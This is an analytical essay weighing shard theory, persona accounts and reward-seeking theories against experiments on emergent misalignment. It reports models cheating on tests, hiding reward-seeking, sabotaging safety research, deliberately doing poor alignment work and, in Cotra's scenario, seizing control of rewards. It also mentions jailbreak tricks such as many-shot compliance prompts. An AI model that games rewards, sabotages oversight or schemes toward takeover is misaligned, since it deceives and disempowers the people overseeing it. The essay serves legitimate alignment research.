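Turner does claim to have made a different prediction in advance, that if a model contains separate drives, it should be possible to strengthen or weaken one of them by changing the model's internal activity while it runs. In 2023 he and his co-workers tried this on a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, as if it had a drive towards each. They recorded its internal activity in the same maze with and without cheese, and took the difference. When they subtracted that difference as the network ran, it largely ignored the cheese.

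They then did something similar with GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI language model. They took the model's internal activity *h* at one point in its processing and replaced it with:

*h* + *c* × (*h* for "Love" − *h* for "Hate")

The number *c* sets the strength of the added term, which researchers call a steering vector. With this term added, the model continued "I hate you because" much more affectionately.

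Turner has said that he derived these experiments from shard theory, and that he predicted the results in a conversation with a critic who expected the opposite. This is a better claim to prediction than anybody has made for emergent misalignment, because it concerns a particular intervention with a visible result, and the prediction could have failed. For the maze project, the team also recorded their individual predictions during the work and asked readers for probabilities before publishing the results. The conversation with the critic left no public record, so we have to rely on Turner's memory of it.

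It is less clear that the success supports shard theory in particular. Andreas had already steered a model in 2022 by setting its starting state to the average for one type of author. He also described a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews and found an artificial neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. By holding that neuron at its highest or lowest value, they controlled whether the model wrote positive or negative reviews. Anybody who knew these results could have expected steering to work without believing in shards. Turner's prediction therefore counts against critics who thought a model's drives couldn't be separated in this way, but it hardly distinguishes shard theory from the simulator account.

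He could have made a similar forecast about cheating. A researcher in 2023 could have used steering vectors to check whether the internal activity that goes with cheating resembles the activity that goes with malice, then predicted how far cheating would spread to malice. This would have partly provided the measurement of overlap that the theory needs.

Turner did say something more general about how the effects of training spread. In a later discussion, when GPT-4 was already in use, he said his forecasts assumed, among other things, that large language models mostly behave in new situations as a naive person would expect after seeing how they behaved in training. The survey by Evans's team found that the result surprised people, but it didn't test this assumption because the respondents were AI safety researchers. Somebody outside the field who watched an assistant plant flaws in beginners'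 programs might well have expected it to be nasty in other ways. Nobody seems to have surveyed the general public before the result came out.

### Learning to cheat from honest answers

In August 2025, after the insecure-code result but before Anthropic's, Azarbal, Turner and colleagues published *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave a model an instruction that encouraged cheating and discarded every answer in which it cheated. They then trained the model on the remaining honest answers, without the instruction, so training never reinforced a cheat. Even so, the model cheated more often than before, including on the kinds of tasks it was trained on.

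The researchers' explanation was that training strengthened the written reasoning that came with the honest answers, as well as the answers themselves. Because of the original instruction, this reasoning focused on cheating more than usual. The researchers concluded that developers may need to reward the right reasons as well as the right results.

This result fits shard theory. In Turner's view, training strengthens the computations that produced an answer, and here those computations included thoughts about how to cheat. If reward strengthened only the behaviour the developers intended, training on honest answers would have made the model more honest.

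However, the experiment is a weak test of the theory. The researchers called the effect surprising, so they had not predicted it. They measured only whether the model cheated, not whether it became deceitful or hostile in other ways, and they used fine-tuning on selected answers rather than reinforcement learning. Supporters of the persona account can also explain the result, since an assistant who keeps thinking about cheating sounds like one who is tempted to do it.

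A shard theorist could have explained the opposite result, a model that became more honest, just as well. In every answer in the training set, the model had considered cheating, or at least had been encouraged to cheat, and then had not done so. On this account, training would have strengthened whatever led the model not to cheat.

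## Did those who expected reward-seeking or unpredictable AI do any better?

Some researchers had warned for years that training with flawed rewards would produce misbehaving models, for reasons that had little to do with characters or shards. One group expected models to learn to pursue a high score, and another expected training to have strange, unforeseeable effects. Both could reasonably feel vindicated when cheating models began to lie and commit sabotage. But a general prediction that something will go wrong is easy to get right, so we need to look at what each group expected and why.

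### From flawed rewards to seizing control

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks and rewards it largely according to human ratings. Cotra assumes that Magma builds the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is enough to automate scientific research, and that Magma takes only the obvious precautions.

1. Alex learns how its own training works. It reads about machine learning, does machine-learning research and constantly receives ratings from people, so these facts become obvious to it.
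2. Human raters make mistakes, so Alex sometimes earns more by misleading them than by being honest. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, for instance, Alex would have scored better by hiding any discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun.
3. Training therefore favours a general strategy of working out what will earn a high score and doing it, whatever the developers intended. Cotra called this "playing the training game".
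4. Magma puts huge numbers of copies of Alex to work, and people can no longer follow what they are doing. Seizing control of the rewards now earns more than pleasing the raters, so the copies try to do that.

The third step could explain why cheating spreads. Suppose dishonesty earns more reward on only ten tasks in a thousand. A model that watches for such opportunities would then earn more than one that is always honest. Training on a few flawed tasks could therefore favour a strategy that affects the model's behaviour on every task. Cotra stressed that Alex's final takeover would result from good generalisation, because Alex would be applying a familiar skill in a new situation. She therefore expected this danger to grow as models improved.

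*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguished several kinds of model that could look alike during training. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" pursues a high score for its own sake, but only within an episode, the period over which training pushes it to do well. A "schemer" scores well now in order to gain power later. Other models pursue whatever the developers are rewarding, or something that usually goes with it. For example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins might learn to pursue gold objects in general.

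Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance of scheming if developers use ordinary methods to train a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals and understands its situation. He agreed with Turner that a model trained by reward need not have reward as a goal. But he still thought reward-seeking was a natural guess, because a model with some other goal, such as satisfying its curiosity, would sometimes give up reward to pursue it, and training would then push against that goal.

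Carlsmith expected reward-seekers and schemers to misbehave differently. A reward-seeker will misbehave openly if it knows this will raise its score, so developers can expose it with what he called an "honest test". It has no reason to support a takeover after the episode ends, or to deliberately do badly on a task whose result people can check. A schemer might do either, but it might also wait until it was very confident nobody would catch it.

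These expectations are more specific than anything the early simulator and shard texts contain about rewarded cheating. Carlsmith was less definite about what a reward-seeker would do in an unfamiliar setting. One might tamper with sensors, another manipulate its human raters, and a third edit its recorded score. He wrote that many "messy questions" remained and called for experiments.

### A character that training gradually distorts

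Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years, in April 2025. It came out two months after the insecure-code result and seven months before Anthropic's cheating result. Scott Alexander, who had argued in 2023 that reward determines which character a model simulates, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

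The scenario combines that idea with training-gaming. After pre-training, its fictional model can simulate any author. Further training gives it a fixed identity as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to make it good at long, difficult tasks, and this gradually distorts the assistant's character. Its idea of honesty may loosen until it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as a lie. It may decide that helping matters more than honesty when the two conflict. It may also start gathering resources or flattering people to be a better assistant, and then come to want these things for their own sake.

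A later model in the scenario, Agent-4, likes succeeding at tasks and treats everything else as an annoying constraint. It ends up deliberately doing poor work on the alignment research that might expose it.

*AI 2027* therefore described, before Anthropic's experiment, how rewarding success could turn a decent assistant into a dishonest one that undermines safety research, which counts in its favour. However, the model that commits the sabotage in the scenario is far more capable than the one Anthropic trained, and does so after much longer training. This model, Agent-4, understands that its aims differ from the company's and schemes to protect its own. Anthropic's model began to misbehave at about the time it learned to cheat on coding tasks, so its misbehaviour looks more like a side effect of the cheating than a plan.

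*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, lists six kinds of goal that Agent-3, an earlier model in the story, might have. Kokotajlo and two co-authors of the scenario estimated the probability that each kind would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in the developers' written instructions | 25% | 5% | 40% |
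| Goals the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward itself | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Goals that went along with reward in training, such as knowledge or power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Anything else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Each column adds up to 250% or more because several kinds of goal can matter at once. On average, each forecaster expected two or three of the six kinds to be prominent, so few findings would count against any of them. Their disagreement about reward is more useful for comparing them, because Kokotajlo gave ten times the probability that Larsen did to models like Agent-3 being driven largely by reward.

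"Anything else" includes the idea that a model picks up its goals from stories about AI. Kokotajlo cited an Anthropic experiment suggesting that reading documents about reward hacking could make a model more likely to cheat. He reasoned that pre-training teaches a model to play many roles, that later training settles it into one of them, and that this role might come from science fiction. This is very close to the persona account, and he recorded it before the cheating result. But the category also included the idea that all intelligent minds converge on an objective morality, so we can infer little from the 50% about how probable he thought the idea about stories was.

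### Does mild gaming grow into tampering?

Denison and colleagues had already tested part of Cotra's story in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They asked whether a model that learns mild ways of gaming its training, such as telling people what they want to hear, will go on to tamper with its reward. The model sometimes did, but at low rates.

Someone who expected reward-seeking would have predicted this, since changing one's own reward is the most direct way to raise it. But a persona theorist could also explain it by saying that an assistant that flatters people for approval may be the sort of character who would change its own reward. A shard theorist could say that training had strengthened a general habit of looking for shortcuts. Because tampering raises the score, the study couldn't show whether a model that learns to cheat will do bad things that earn it nothing.

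The paper's many contributors don't divide neatly into rival camps either. They include MacDiarmid, who later worked on Anthropic's cheating study, Hubinger, who had co-written *Conditioning Predictive Models*, and Marks, who later co-wrote the persona selection essay.

### Did the bad behaviour raise the score?

If a model misbehaves to get a high score, its misbehaviour should generally help it get one. Much of what the insecure-code model did could not have helped. In his talk, Evans showed answers in which the model claimed AI was superior to humans, and others in which it gave dangerous advice without mentioning the danger. He told 80,000 Hours that when the model suggested a bored user take a bunch of sleeping pills, it sometimes seemed to be joking, but that its praise for Hitler often seemed sincere. OpenAI's researchers later found that a misaligned reasoning model sometimes wrote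 that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona", which also doesn't look like an attempt to please a grader.

A defender of the training-gaming account could point out that the insecure-code experiment used imitation rather than reward, but Carlsmith defined "reward" loosely enough to include the feedback in imitation training. A model that wanted to do well in that training would have written insecure code when asked for code, but would have had no reason to praise Hitler when asked about dinner guests. The account also gives no obvious reason why the wider misbehaviour almost disappears when users in the training data ask for the vulnerabilities.

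Cotra's larger forecast is harder to test this way. She expected ordinary safety training to remove most visible misconduct, such as prejudiced speech or encouraging self-harm, but leave a model that looked safe and still pursued reward. Betley and colleagues gave their model no such training after fine-tuning it on insecure code, so its open misconduct doesn't contradict her. In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra wrote that she would expect a takeover eventually even if developers tested for bad behaviour and trained it away. If none happened, she thought it would be because people had become worried enough to change their approach. Good behaviour in today's models therefore can't refute her forecast.

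The reward-seeking account does better when models learn to cheat through reward. Cotra had predicted that a model would want a high score and hide this, as Anthropic's cheating model did in the exchange Evans described. Qi, Wright and colleagues' Claude model fits Carlsmith's description of a reward-seeker even more closely, because it appeared well behaved when it had no clear grader to satisfy.

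But Anthropic's model also tried to sabotage safety research. Carlsmith expected such sabotage mainly from schemers, because a reward-seeker gains nothing from sabotage that brings benefits only after the episode. A competent schemer, however, would not have written down its plans where researchers could read them. Evans thinks current models are "not super strategic" and often give themselves away like this. The model therefore doesn't fit either type well, though Carlsmith allowed for models with mixed motives.

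The model may instead have been playing the part of an AI that wants reward. AI safety researchers, including Cotra and Carlsmith, had been writing about such systems for years, and their work may well have been in its training data. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the model still pursues reward when that means acting out of character. For example, if a harmless, dull answer would score highest, a model that really wanted reward would give that answer.

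Evans mentioned another case that is hard to explain with the training-gaming account. Anthropic had trained some models to comply with every request, including harmful ones, to measure how dangerous a model without safeguards might be. These models turned out to have some unintended malicious tendencies as well. A model that was only trying to score well would have learned to comply, but would have had no reason to turn malicious. The persona account explains this more easily, because someone who will help with anything probably isn't a very good person. But its supporters have to explain why Betley and colleagues' jailbroken model, which had also learned to comply with harmful requests, showed so little of the wider misbehaviour.

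Other evidence fits both accounts, so it doesn't favour either. The insecure-code effect was stronger in more capable models, and Cotra had expected the kind of misalignment she described to get worse as models improved. But Evans suggested that weaker models may show less of the effect because they miss what is wrong with the training examples. To see it, a model has to spot the vulnerability, notice that nobody mentioned it, and realise that an inexperienced user may rely on the code.

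Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AI models seek to *appear* successful, sometimes at the expense of other objectives. The author considers this fairly similar to reward-seeking, but suspects that most of it comes from a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training rather than a single goal. If so, Cotra and Carlsmith were roughly right about how such models behave but less right about what drives that behaviour.

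### Being right for the wrong reason

Cholera spreads through contaminated water, but in the 1840s many British reformers blamed foul air from sewage. They predicted that removing the sewage would reduce the disease, and in the long run they were right. But the same theory led them to flush London's sewage into the Thames, which supplied many households with drinking water. They deserve credit for recognising that sewage was dangerous, but their mistake about how it caused disease made some of their advice harmful.

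We can give a theory of AI partial credit in the same way, by splitting its forecast into parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under a reward-seeking theory, cheating has a 60% chance of spreading to other bad behaviour. If it does spread, there is only a 10% chance that the model will also do villainous things that earn no reward. Under a persona theory, those chances are 40% and 50%.

| What researchers observe | Reward-seeking theory | Persona theory | Which theory gains |
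|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating spreads | 60% | 40% | Reward-seeking, by 1.5 to 1 |
| Cheating spreads and includes unrewarded villainy | 6% | 20% | Persona, by about 3.3 to 1 |

The reward-seeking theory did better at predicting whether cheating would spread, but worse overall once the details of how the model misbehaved are counted. On spread alone, it did six times as well as a sceptic who had given cheating a 10% chance of spreading.

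The people who expected reward-seeking deserve partial credit. They argued early and in detail that rewarding a model for exploiting mistakes could lead to deception well beyond those mistakes. Anyone who thought reward hacking was a harmless quirk should have taken them more seriously. Their explanation fits some models trained by reward, but not the villainous answers that first drew attention to emergent misalignment.

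The choice of explanation affects what developers should do. Cotra argued that instructing a model not to cheat would not stop it from playing the training game as long as dishonesty was still sometimes rewarded. The British experiment supports her, because Golechha and colleagues' models learned to cheat after being asked not to. If the whole problem is reward-seeking, developers should concentrate on fixing the scoring. But Betley and colleagues' experiment, in which the user asked for insecure code, suggests that changing the request can also limit how far bad behaviour spreads. Someone who trusted only Cotra's explanation would have had little reason to try changing the request.

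### Did anyone need a theory?

Some people have argued that emergent misalignment is what we should expect if nobody can predict how training will generalise. In an online discussion among people concerned with AI alignment, one participant said that emergent misalignment was exactly the kind of thing they would have predicted five years earlier. They had always assumed that training would generalise in crazy ways, and that the only near-certainty was that developers would not get what they wanted. They thought a model might come to care about controlling its own reward, about some moral principle that people don't understand, or about predicting text in some ideal sense.

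Another participant agreed that complex systems nobody understands will probably do unexpected and unwanted things, but argued that the results were more specific than that. The misaligned models behaved like cartoon villains, whereas many people had expected alien motives that were hard to interpret. The villainy seemed to come from human writing about malicious characters, not from a flawed reward. It also appeared in base models, and was surprisingly easy to reverse with a small number of good examples.

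The first participant thought this was the wrong lesson, because emergent misalignment was only one surprising way for training to go wrong and others would follow. Learning to fix this one would not, in their view, show that anyone could predict or control the rest.

OpenAI's researchers confirmed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a small amount of training can undo much of the effect. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's good behaviour. However, some of these recoveries may be less complete than they look, since Dubiński and colleagues later found misbehaviour that the standard questions miss.

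The villainy in these results was recognisably human, but that doesn't show that alien motives are rare. Betley and colleagues filtered out incoherent answers, and most later studies counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed something like malice or a desire for power. A model with an alien motive might have given answers that the researchers discarded as nonsense or judged harmless. Someone in the discussion raised a similar worry, that inhuman behaviour may be harder to point at.

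The participant who claimed to have expected the result wrote that after it was known, but Cotra had published a similar view in 2022. She thought that if Alex did not pursue reward, it might have a "complex alien psychology", with motives that emerged from training in a complex and chaotic way. She compared this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but gave them desires for companionship, money and prestige. She thought some of the drives that training rewarded might make no sense to people. This is an early and fairly clear statement that a model's motives could be very different from the reward that shaped them. But it doesn't lead us to expect a model to praise Nazis, and Cotra thought that Alex would probably try to take over, whatever its motives were.

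If the view that training generalises unpredictably means only that anything could happen, no result would count against it. Claude's sabotage and Yudelson and Ivanov's null result would both fit it, so neither supports it.

The claim that developers will not get what they want is easier to test, because good behaviour in settings far from training would count against it. Another participant in the discussion offered Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, as an example. It seemed to care about human values in a wide range of situations, including some its developers had not planned for. The participant added that predictions from 2022 about models hiding their reasoning in code had held up poorly. They thought all this justified a modest update of about one bit, meaning that the evidence was about twice as probable if good behaviour generalises well as if it does not. Someone who had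 put the chance that it generalises well at 50% would raise it to about 67%.

Others were less impressed, pointing out that researchers could still supervise these models fairly closely and that stronger models might behave differently under weaker supervision. They also cited strange behaviour by commercial models, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot and a Gemini model that kept denying the year was 2025.

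The claim that generalisation is unpredictable can also be tested directly, by asking people or machines to predict from the training data how a model will change. If the claim were true, no forecasting method should do better than chance on new cases. Chen and colleagues' system clearly did, so at least some effects of fine-tuning are predictable.

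## Could the persona account have explained the opposite result equally well?

Marks and colleagues meant the persona selection model to be more definite than the view that training generalises unpredictably. They describe it precisely enough that we can write it as a formula, apply it to the insecure-code experiment, and check whether it could have accounted just as easily for a model that stayed well behaved.

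### The model as a formula

The formula treats each training example, a request *x* paired with a response *y*, as evidence about who the Assistant is. For each character *h* that the Assistant might be:

new probability of *h* = old probability of *h* × P(*y* given *x* and *h*) / *Z*

Here P(*y* given *x* and *h*) is how often character *h* would give response *y* to request *x*, and *Z* again makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Z* is also the average chance of that response across all the characters, so a character gains probability if it is more likely than average to respond that way.

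Training leaves a range of possible characters, and the text of a conversation can narrow it further. Marks and colleagues use this to explain a trick in which a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests. Enough examples provide overwhelming evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything.

If two characters would give a response equally often, training on that response doesn't change the odds between them. In the insecure-code experiment, a coder who is malicious everywhere and a coder who is malicious only in code would write the same code, so the 6,000 examples can't distinguish between them. Whether the malice spreads depends on which character the model gave a higher probability before training. Marks and colleagues rely on the idea that a person who does one bad thing is more likely to do another. This is reasonable to believe about people, but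 it is an assumption about those initial probabilities, which nobody measured before the experiment.

### What could count against it?

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant's character explains everything an AI system does. They accept that post-training can teach abilities that no character in the pre-training text had, such as using the format for operating software tools. They also accept that a model sometimes drops out of character or portrays the character badly.

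Marks and colleagues explain most of the awkward evidence by saying that the model portrays its character badly. Language models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. People rarely talk like this. Marks and colleagues compare such mistakes to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Neither possibility suggests that the author had stopped writing the character, but using the number as part of a coded message to readers would.

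In the arithmetic case, they suspect that the model combines two conflicting beliefs about the Assistant, that it answers "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about sums and that it is knowledgeable. Some near-gibberish strings make a model comply with harmful requests, which they compare to getting the story's author drunk.

These explanations are plausible, since a model that can't count letters can't portray somebody who can. But the claim that a model portrays its persona poorly could also explain almost any other surprising result. It would be a better explanation if it included a prediction, such as that these mistakes will become rarer as models improve while the Assistant's values stay the same.

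Another of their experiments is hard to count for or against the account. They wrote a user's message that proposed tossing a coin to choose between working out the odds of a dice roll and writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result of the toss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the base model usually gave the two results about equal chances.

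The missing words were the user's, so a model that kept its characters separate would have had no reason to favour the Assistant's preferred task. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against the extreme view that a trained model is still only a text predictor. They suggest that the underlying model may have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's, that it may have learned to expect stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or that the Assistant's traits may have leaked into other characters. They don't think their observations do much to decide between these explanations.

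The account can also support opposite predictions about the same training. Marks and colleagues clearly expect that training a model to keep its instructions secret by denying it has any will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, so they recommend training it to say that it can't share them. However, their appendix describes a model trained to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to portray Alice, who knows the results and pretends not to, or it might switch, for those questions only, to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Bob would be telling the truth, so in that case the training would involve no dishonesty that could spread.

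If denying its instructions left a model as honest as before, a supporter of the persona account could therefore say that the model had learned to switch characters. Marks and colleagues present the Bob case as deception that doesn't come from any character, so they couldn't fairly count it as a success for the account, though they wouldn't have to count it as a failure either.

### The argument below the essay

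In discussion of the essay, a critic wrote that for most of its evidence, an equally plausible story could have explained the opposite result. The critic's example was insecure code. Secure code is hard to write, so most people who write insecure code are badly trained and mean no harm. A model that learned to write insecure code should therefore infer that the Assistant is an ordinary, well-meaning but unskilled programmer, and its behaviour elsewhere shouldn't change.

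Sam Marks replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes, because someone asks for a simple piece of code and the response adds a vulnerability for no apparent reason. He found it implausible that such responses are associated more with good intentions than with sarcasm or malice in the text models learn from. He added that a null result would not have been strong evidence against the persona account, but that counting it as evidence for the account would have been absurd.

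The actual result can count strongly in favour of the persona account even if the opposite result would have counted only weakly against it. Suppose broad misalignment had a 30% chance under the persona account and a 3% chance under the rival view. Seeing the misalignment then favours the persona account by 10 to 1. Not seeing it would have favoured the rival by only about 1.4 to 1, because a null result was likely under both views. But nobody can consistently count both outcomes in favour of the same theory, as the critic suspected Marks would have done.

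The critic was unconvinced that the examples looked malicious. Many programmers write database queries that an attacker can hijack, especially in old code or code meant only for private use. Giving everybody permission to read, change and run a file is harder to excuse, but people often do it to get rid of an error message.

Marks estimated that about a sixth of the training examples gave files these open permissions without being asked. He then picked another example at random from an app for entering medical and insurance details. The user had supplied incomplete code, and the response completed it with a data-loading function. Python's documentation has a warning in a large red box never to use this function on untrusted data. In examples like this, the model writes only a few lines, and they always contain a vulnerability. Marks thought the database query used as an illustration in the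 original paper was unusually realistic for this data set.

The critic also had an argument that doesn't depend on how the code looks. Malicious people may write insecure code more often than others do, but they are so rare that most insecure code still comes from unskilled programmers. The persona account would then predict a model that is harmless 99% of the time after training. Broad misalignment would count against the account, because it would mean the model treated nearly everyone who writes such code as malicious.

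Marks answered that the rarity of malice doesn't matter, because the test is whether the fine-tuned model misbehaves more than the original. The original model also reflects that rarity, so comparing the two removes it as a factor. He added that openly malicious answers are still quite rare in the fine-tuned models. He also wrote that he and the critic agreed malice was the more likely explanation of insecure code, although the critic had just denied this. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that malicious people write such code more often than others do, and the critic did accept that insecure code is more likely than other code to be malicious.

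They also disagreed about hindsight. Marks said that he and many others had been sceptical of the persona view until they saw emergent misalignment, so he hadn't gone looking for evidence to fit a conclusion he already held. The critic replied that if emergent misalignment hadn't occurred, its absence might have convinced Marks instead. Marks's history shows that he changed his mind in response to evidence, but not that the opposite result would have left him sceptical. To rule out the critic's possibility, someone would have had to record which result would support the persona view before knowing the result.

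### Putting numbers on the disagreement

We can see who is right by putting invented numbers into the formula. Suppose the model starts with three hypotheses about the Assistant.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of writing the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 90% | 0.1% |
| Careless | 9.9% | 20% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 90% |

After one flawed example, the formula gives a 92% chance that the Assistant is careless, and about 4% each that it is honest or malicious. The critic and Marks are both right, because carelessness is by far the best explanation of the code and malice is about forty times as probable as before.

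Further examples change this, because a malicious coder plants the flaw nearly every time, while a careless one makes the mistake only sometimes. The next table shows the probability that the Assistant is malicious. The first column of results uses the numbers above. The other columns change only how often a malicious coder would write this flaw.

| Independent examples | Malicious coder writes the flaw 90% of the time | 20%, the same as a careless coder | 1%, because it is too easy to spot |
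|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 48% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1% | almost 0 |

In the first case, ten examples are enough to make malice almost certain. In the second, the probability of malice rises tenfold as the examples rule out the honest character, but it never exceeds the probability of carelessness, however many examples follow. A researcher who sampled a few dozen answers from such a model would probably report no effect. In the third case, malice becomes less probable. This is plausible because a clever saboteur would avoid a flaw that any reviewer could notice.

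Marks is therefore right that the account usually predicts the direction of the change. Malice becomes more probable as long as malicious people are more likely than the average character to write the flawed code, as they surely are for most flaws. But the critic is right that the change could be any size, from undetectable to total, depending on numbers that neither of them had. Their dispute over file permissions and database queries was about which column of the table applies.

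The formula also predicts a larger effect than Betley and colleagues found. With 6,000 independent examples, the first column would leave no doubt that the Assistant is malicious. But their model answered most questions normally, and the effect was very weak with 2,000 examples. A supporter can explain this by saying that a malicious character may behave well most of the time to avoid suspicion, that the examples aren't independent because they all came from one process, or that a training example may count for much less than a full piece of evidence.

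If 2,000 examples count as one, the first column gives a 4% chance of malice after 2,000 examples and 48% after 6,000. We chose to count 2,000 examples as one because that reproduces the experiment's pattern, weak at first and then strong. The match therefore doesn't support the account, just as fitting the spring measurements perfectly didn't support the overfitted curve. To test the account, we would need a new case, such as a model trained on 4,000 examples, for which the same numbers give a 17% chance.

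Marks and colleagues don't commit to numbers like these. They discuss the strict view that fine-tuning is nothing more than this kind of updating on evidence, and find it somewhat too strong for what researchers have observed. For example, a small share of the internal features in trained assistants has no counterpart in the base model. Their weaker position is easier to believe, but it also means a wrong number from the formula wouldn't refute it.

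### The model that used old bird names

Marks's best reply to the critic cited a different experiment. Betley, Evans and others fine-tuned a model to give obsolete names from John James Audubon's 1830s work *The Birds of America* when asked to name a bird species. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. It named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said the United States had 38 states.

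The persona account explains this result easily, because most people who used these names lived in the 19th century. Marks said he couldn't see how he would have presented a null result as support. The critic tried to do so by suggesting that hobbyists who use old names for fun might outnumber the Victorians, since the internet contains far more text than survives from the 1800s. But the critic had no real example of such a group and conceded that the idea was a stretch.

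The formula shows why the birds are a better case than the code. Suppose one text in a thousand comes from the 19th century, a writer of that time would use the old name half the time, and a modern writer would use it once in ten thousand times. One example then raises the probability of a 19th-century author from 0.1% to about 83%. Because the old name is 5,000 times as likely from a 19th-century writer as from a modern one, even a large error in the assumed share of 19th-century texts makes little difference after a few examples. With insecure code, a malicious author was only four and a half times as likely as a careless one to produce the flaw.

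Even here, the account constrains the general direction more than the details. Audubon's book dates from the 1830s, when the United States had about 26 states. It had 38 only between 1876 and 1889, so a forecast based on the book's date would have been right about the century but wrong about the decade.

Marks and colleagues cite another experiment by Betley and co-workers in which the opposite result would have been easier to explain. Betley's team trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, and it behaved like the killer of the first film when told that the year was 1984. The training examples fit a character who is good in every year and a character who follows the plots of the films equally well. The films make the latter a natural guess. But if the model had stayed good in 1984, a supporter of the persona account could have said that the training had given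 it plenty of evidence of a kind character and none of a cruel one.

The critic's complaint is mostly wrong about the bird names, partly right about insecure code, and largely right about the Terminator. How far it holds depends on how much more often one character would produce the training examples than another, which someone could estimate before an experiment.

### The same reasoning applied to cheating

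Cheating on a programming test is weaker evidence of malice than planting a security flaw in a beginner's code, because it doesn't obviously hurt anybody. A dishonest contractor might end the program early so that the test script records a pass, but so might a student with a deadline, somebody who enjoys beating puzzles, or a tester who wants to show that the script is broken. Only some of these people would go on to sabotage a colleague's research.

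This gives a supporter of the persona account a character for nearly every result so far.

| After the model learned to cheat | A character who would explain it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude model tried to sabotage safety research | A dishonest worker with something to hide |
| OpenAI's o3-mini made more false claims about its tools, but showed no malice on the main questions | A corner-cutter who passes off unfinished work |
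| Yudelson and Ivanov's GPT-OSS 120B cheated on new tasks and changed little else | A puzzle-solver who treats tests as a game |

Each explanation is sensible, but none predicts which model will come to portray which character. The models were pre-trained on somewhat different text and learned different cheats, so the differences between them may be real consequences of the persona account. To show this, a supporter would have to derive those differences from the training data without looking at the results.

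The persona account does make a definite prediction in one case. Someone who cheats after being told that cheating is unsafe and completely unacceptable is probably a worse person than someone who cheats without any warning, so rewarding a model for cheating despite the warning should spread the bad behaviour further. Yudelson and Ivanov's GPT-OSS cheated despite such a warning, but its behaviour did not change more widely. This counts somewhat against the account, though their training may have been too weak.

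When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined their two settings, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat and became less misaligned than before. This result also goes against the persona account, since it is hard to think of a character whose cheating would be evidence of virtue. The reinforcement learning may have reduced some of the misalignment the model had learned from documents about cheating, but that explanation doesn't depend on what cheating suggests about the Assistant.

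A supporter can also defend the account by pointing out that it allows post-training to teach new abilities. If GPT-OSS merely learned how to beat a test script, it acquired a skill, which needn't reveal anything about character. One reader of the essay asked why training should be able to add abilities to a character but only select among dispositions that already exist. The question matters here because cheating takes both know-how and a willingness to use it. If we call cheating a disposition whenever it spreads and an ability whenever it doesn't, no result can count against the account. Marks and colleagues don't give a rule for telling abilities from dispositions, and they leave the question of what kinds of learning their model rules out to future work.

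The persona account also overlaps with its rivals. When a reader asked how it differed from the gradual distortion of character in *AI 2027*, a co-author of the essay replied that power-seeking and gaming of evaluations could come from either the Assistant or the underlying model, and that there wasn't yet good evidence to tell which. If Claude's sabotage fits both explanations, it is stronger evidence that something in the model learned to misbehave than that a character did.

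### Eight papers explained afterwards

Roger Dearnaley, who had warned in January 2024 about rewarding manipulative assistants, made the largest attempt to explain the results after the fact. In 2026 he reviewed eight papers on emergent misalignment and related effects, four from Evans's group and four involving researchers at the large AI companies. For nearly every finding, he asked whether simulator theory would have predicted it. After three papers, he judged the theory's record perfect.

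He acknowledged that it is always easy to claim afterwards that something was obvious, and easy to fool oneself about it. He also admitted that nobody guided by simulator theory had found emergent misalignment first, although they could have run the experiments at least a year earlier.

Before he started, Dearnaley adjusted the theory in ways he called obvious in retrospect. The original theory dealt with base models, so he added a strong initial preference for helpful, harmless and honest characters. He also allowed for the ways developers suppress unlikely outputs. For narrow fine-tuning, he added that the model gives too much weight to a concentrated set of examples, forgets some of what it knew, and tends to drift back when trained on something else. Researchers had other reasons to believe in most of these effects, so he didn't invent them to save the theory.

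However, they are compatible with a wide range of results. Dearnaley described the insecure-code model as a mixture of the old helpful assistant, the sort of characters who plant flaws in code, and some general damage. The sizes of these parts depend on how long and how fast the training went. He had no way of calculating them, so his description would have fitted a misalignment rate of 2%, 20% or 60%.

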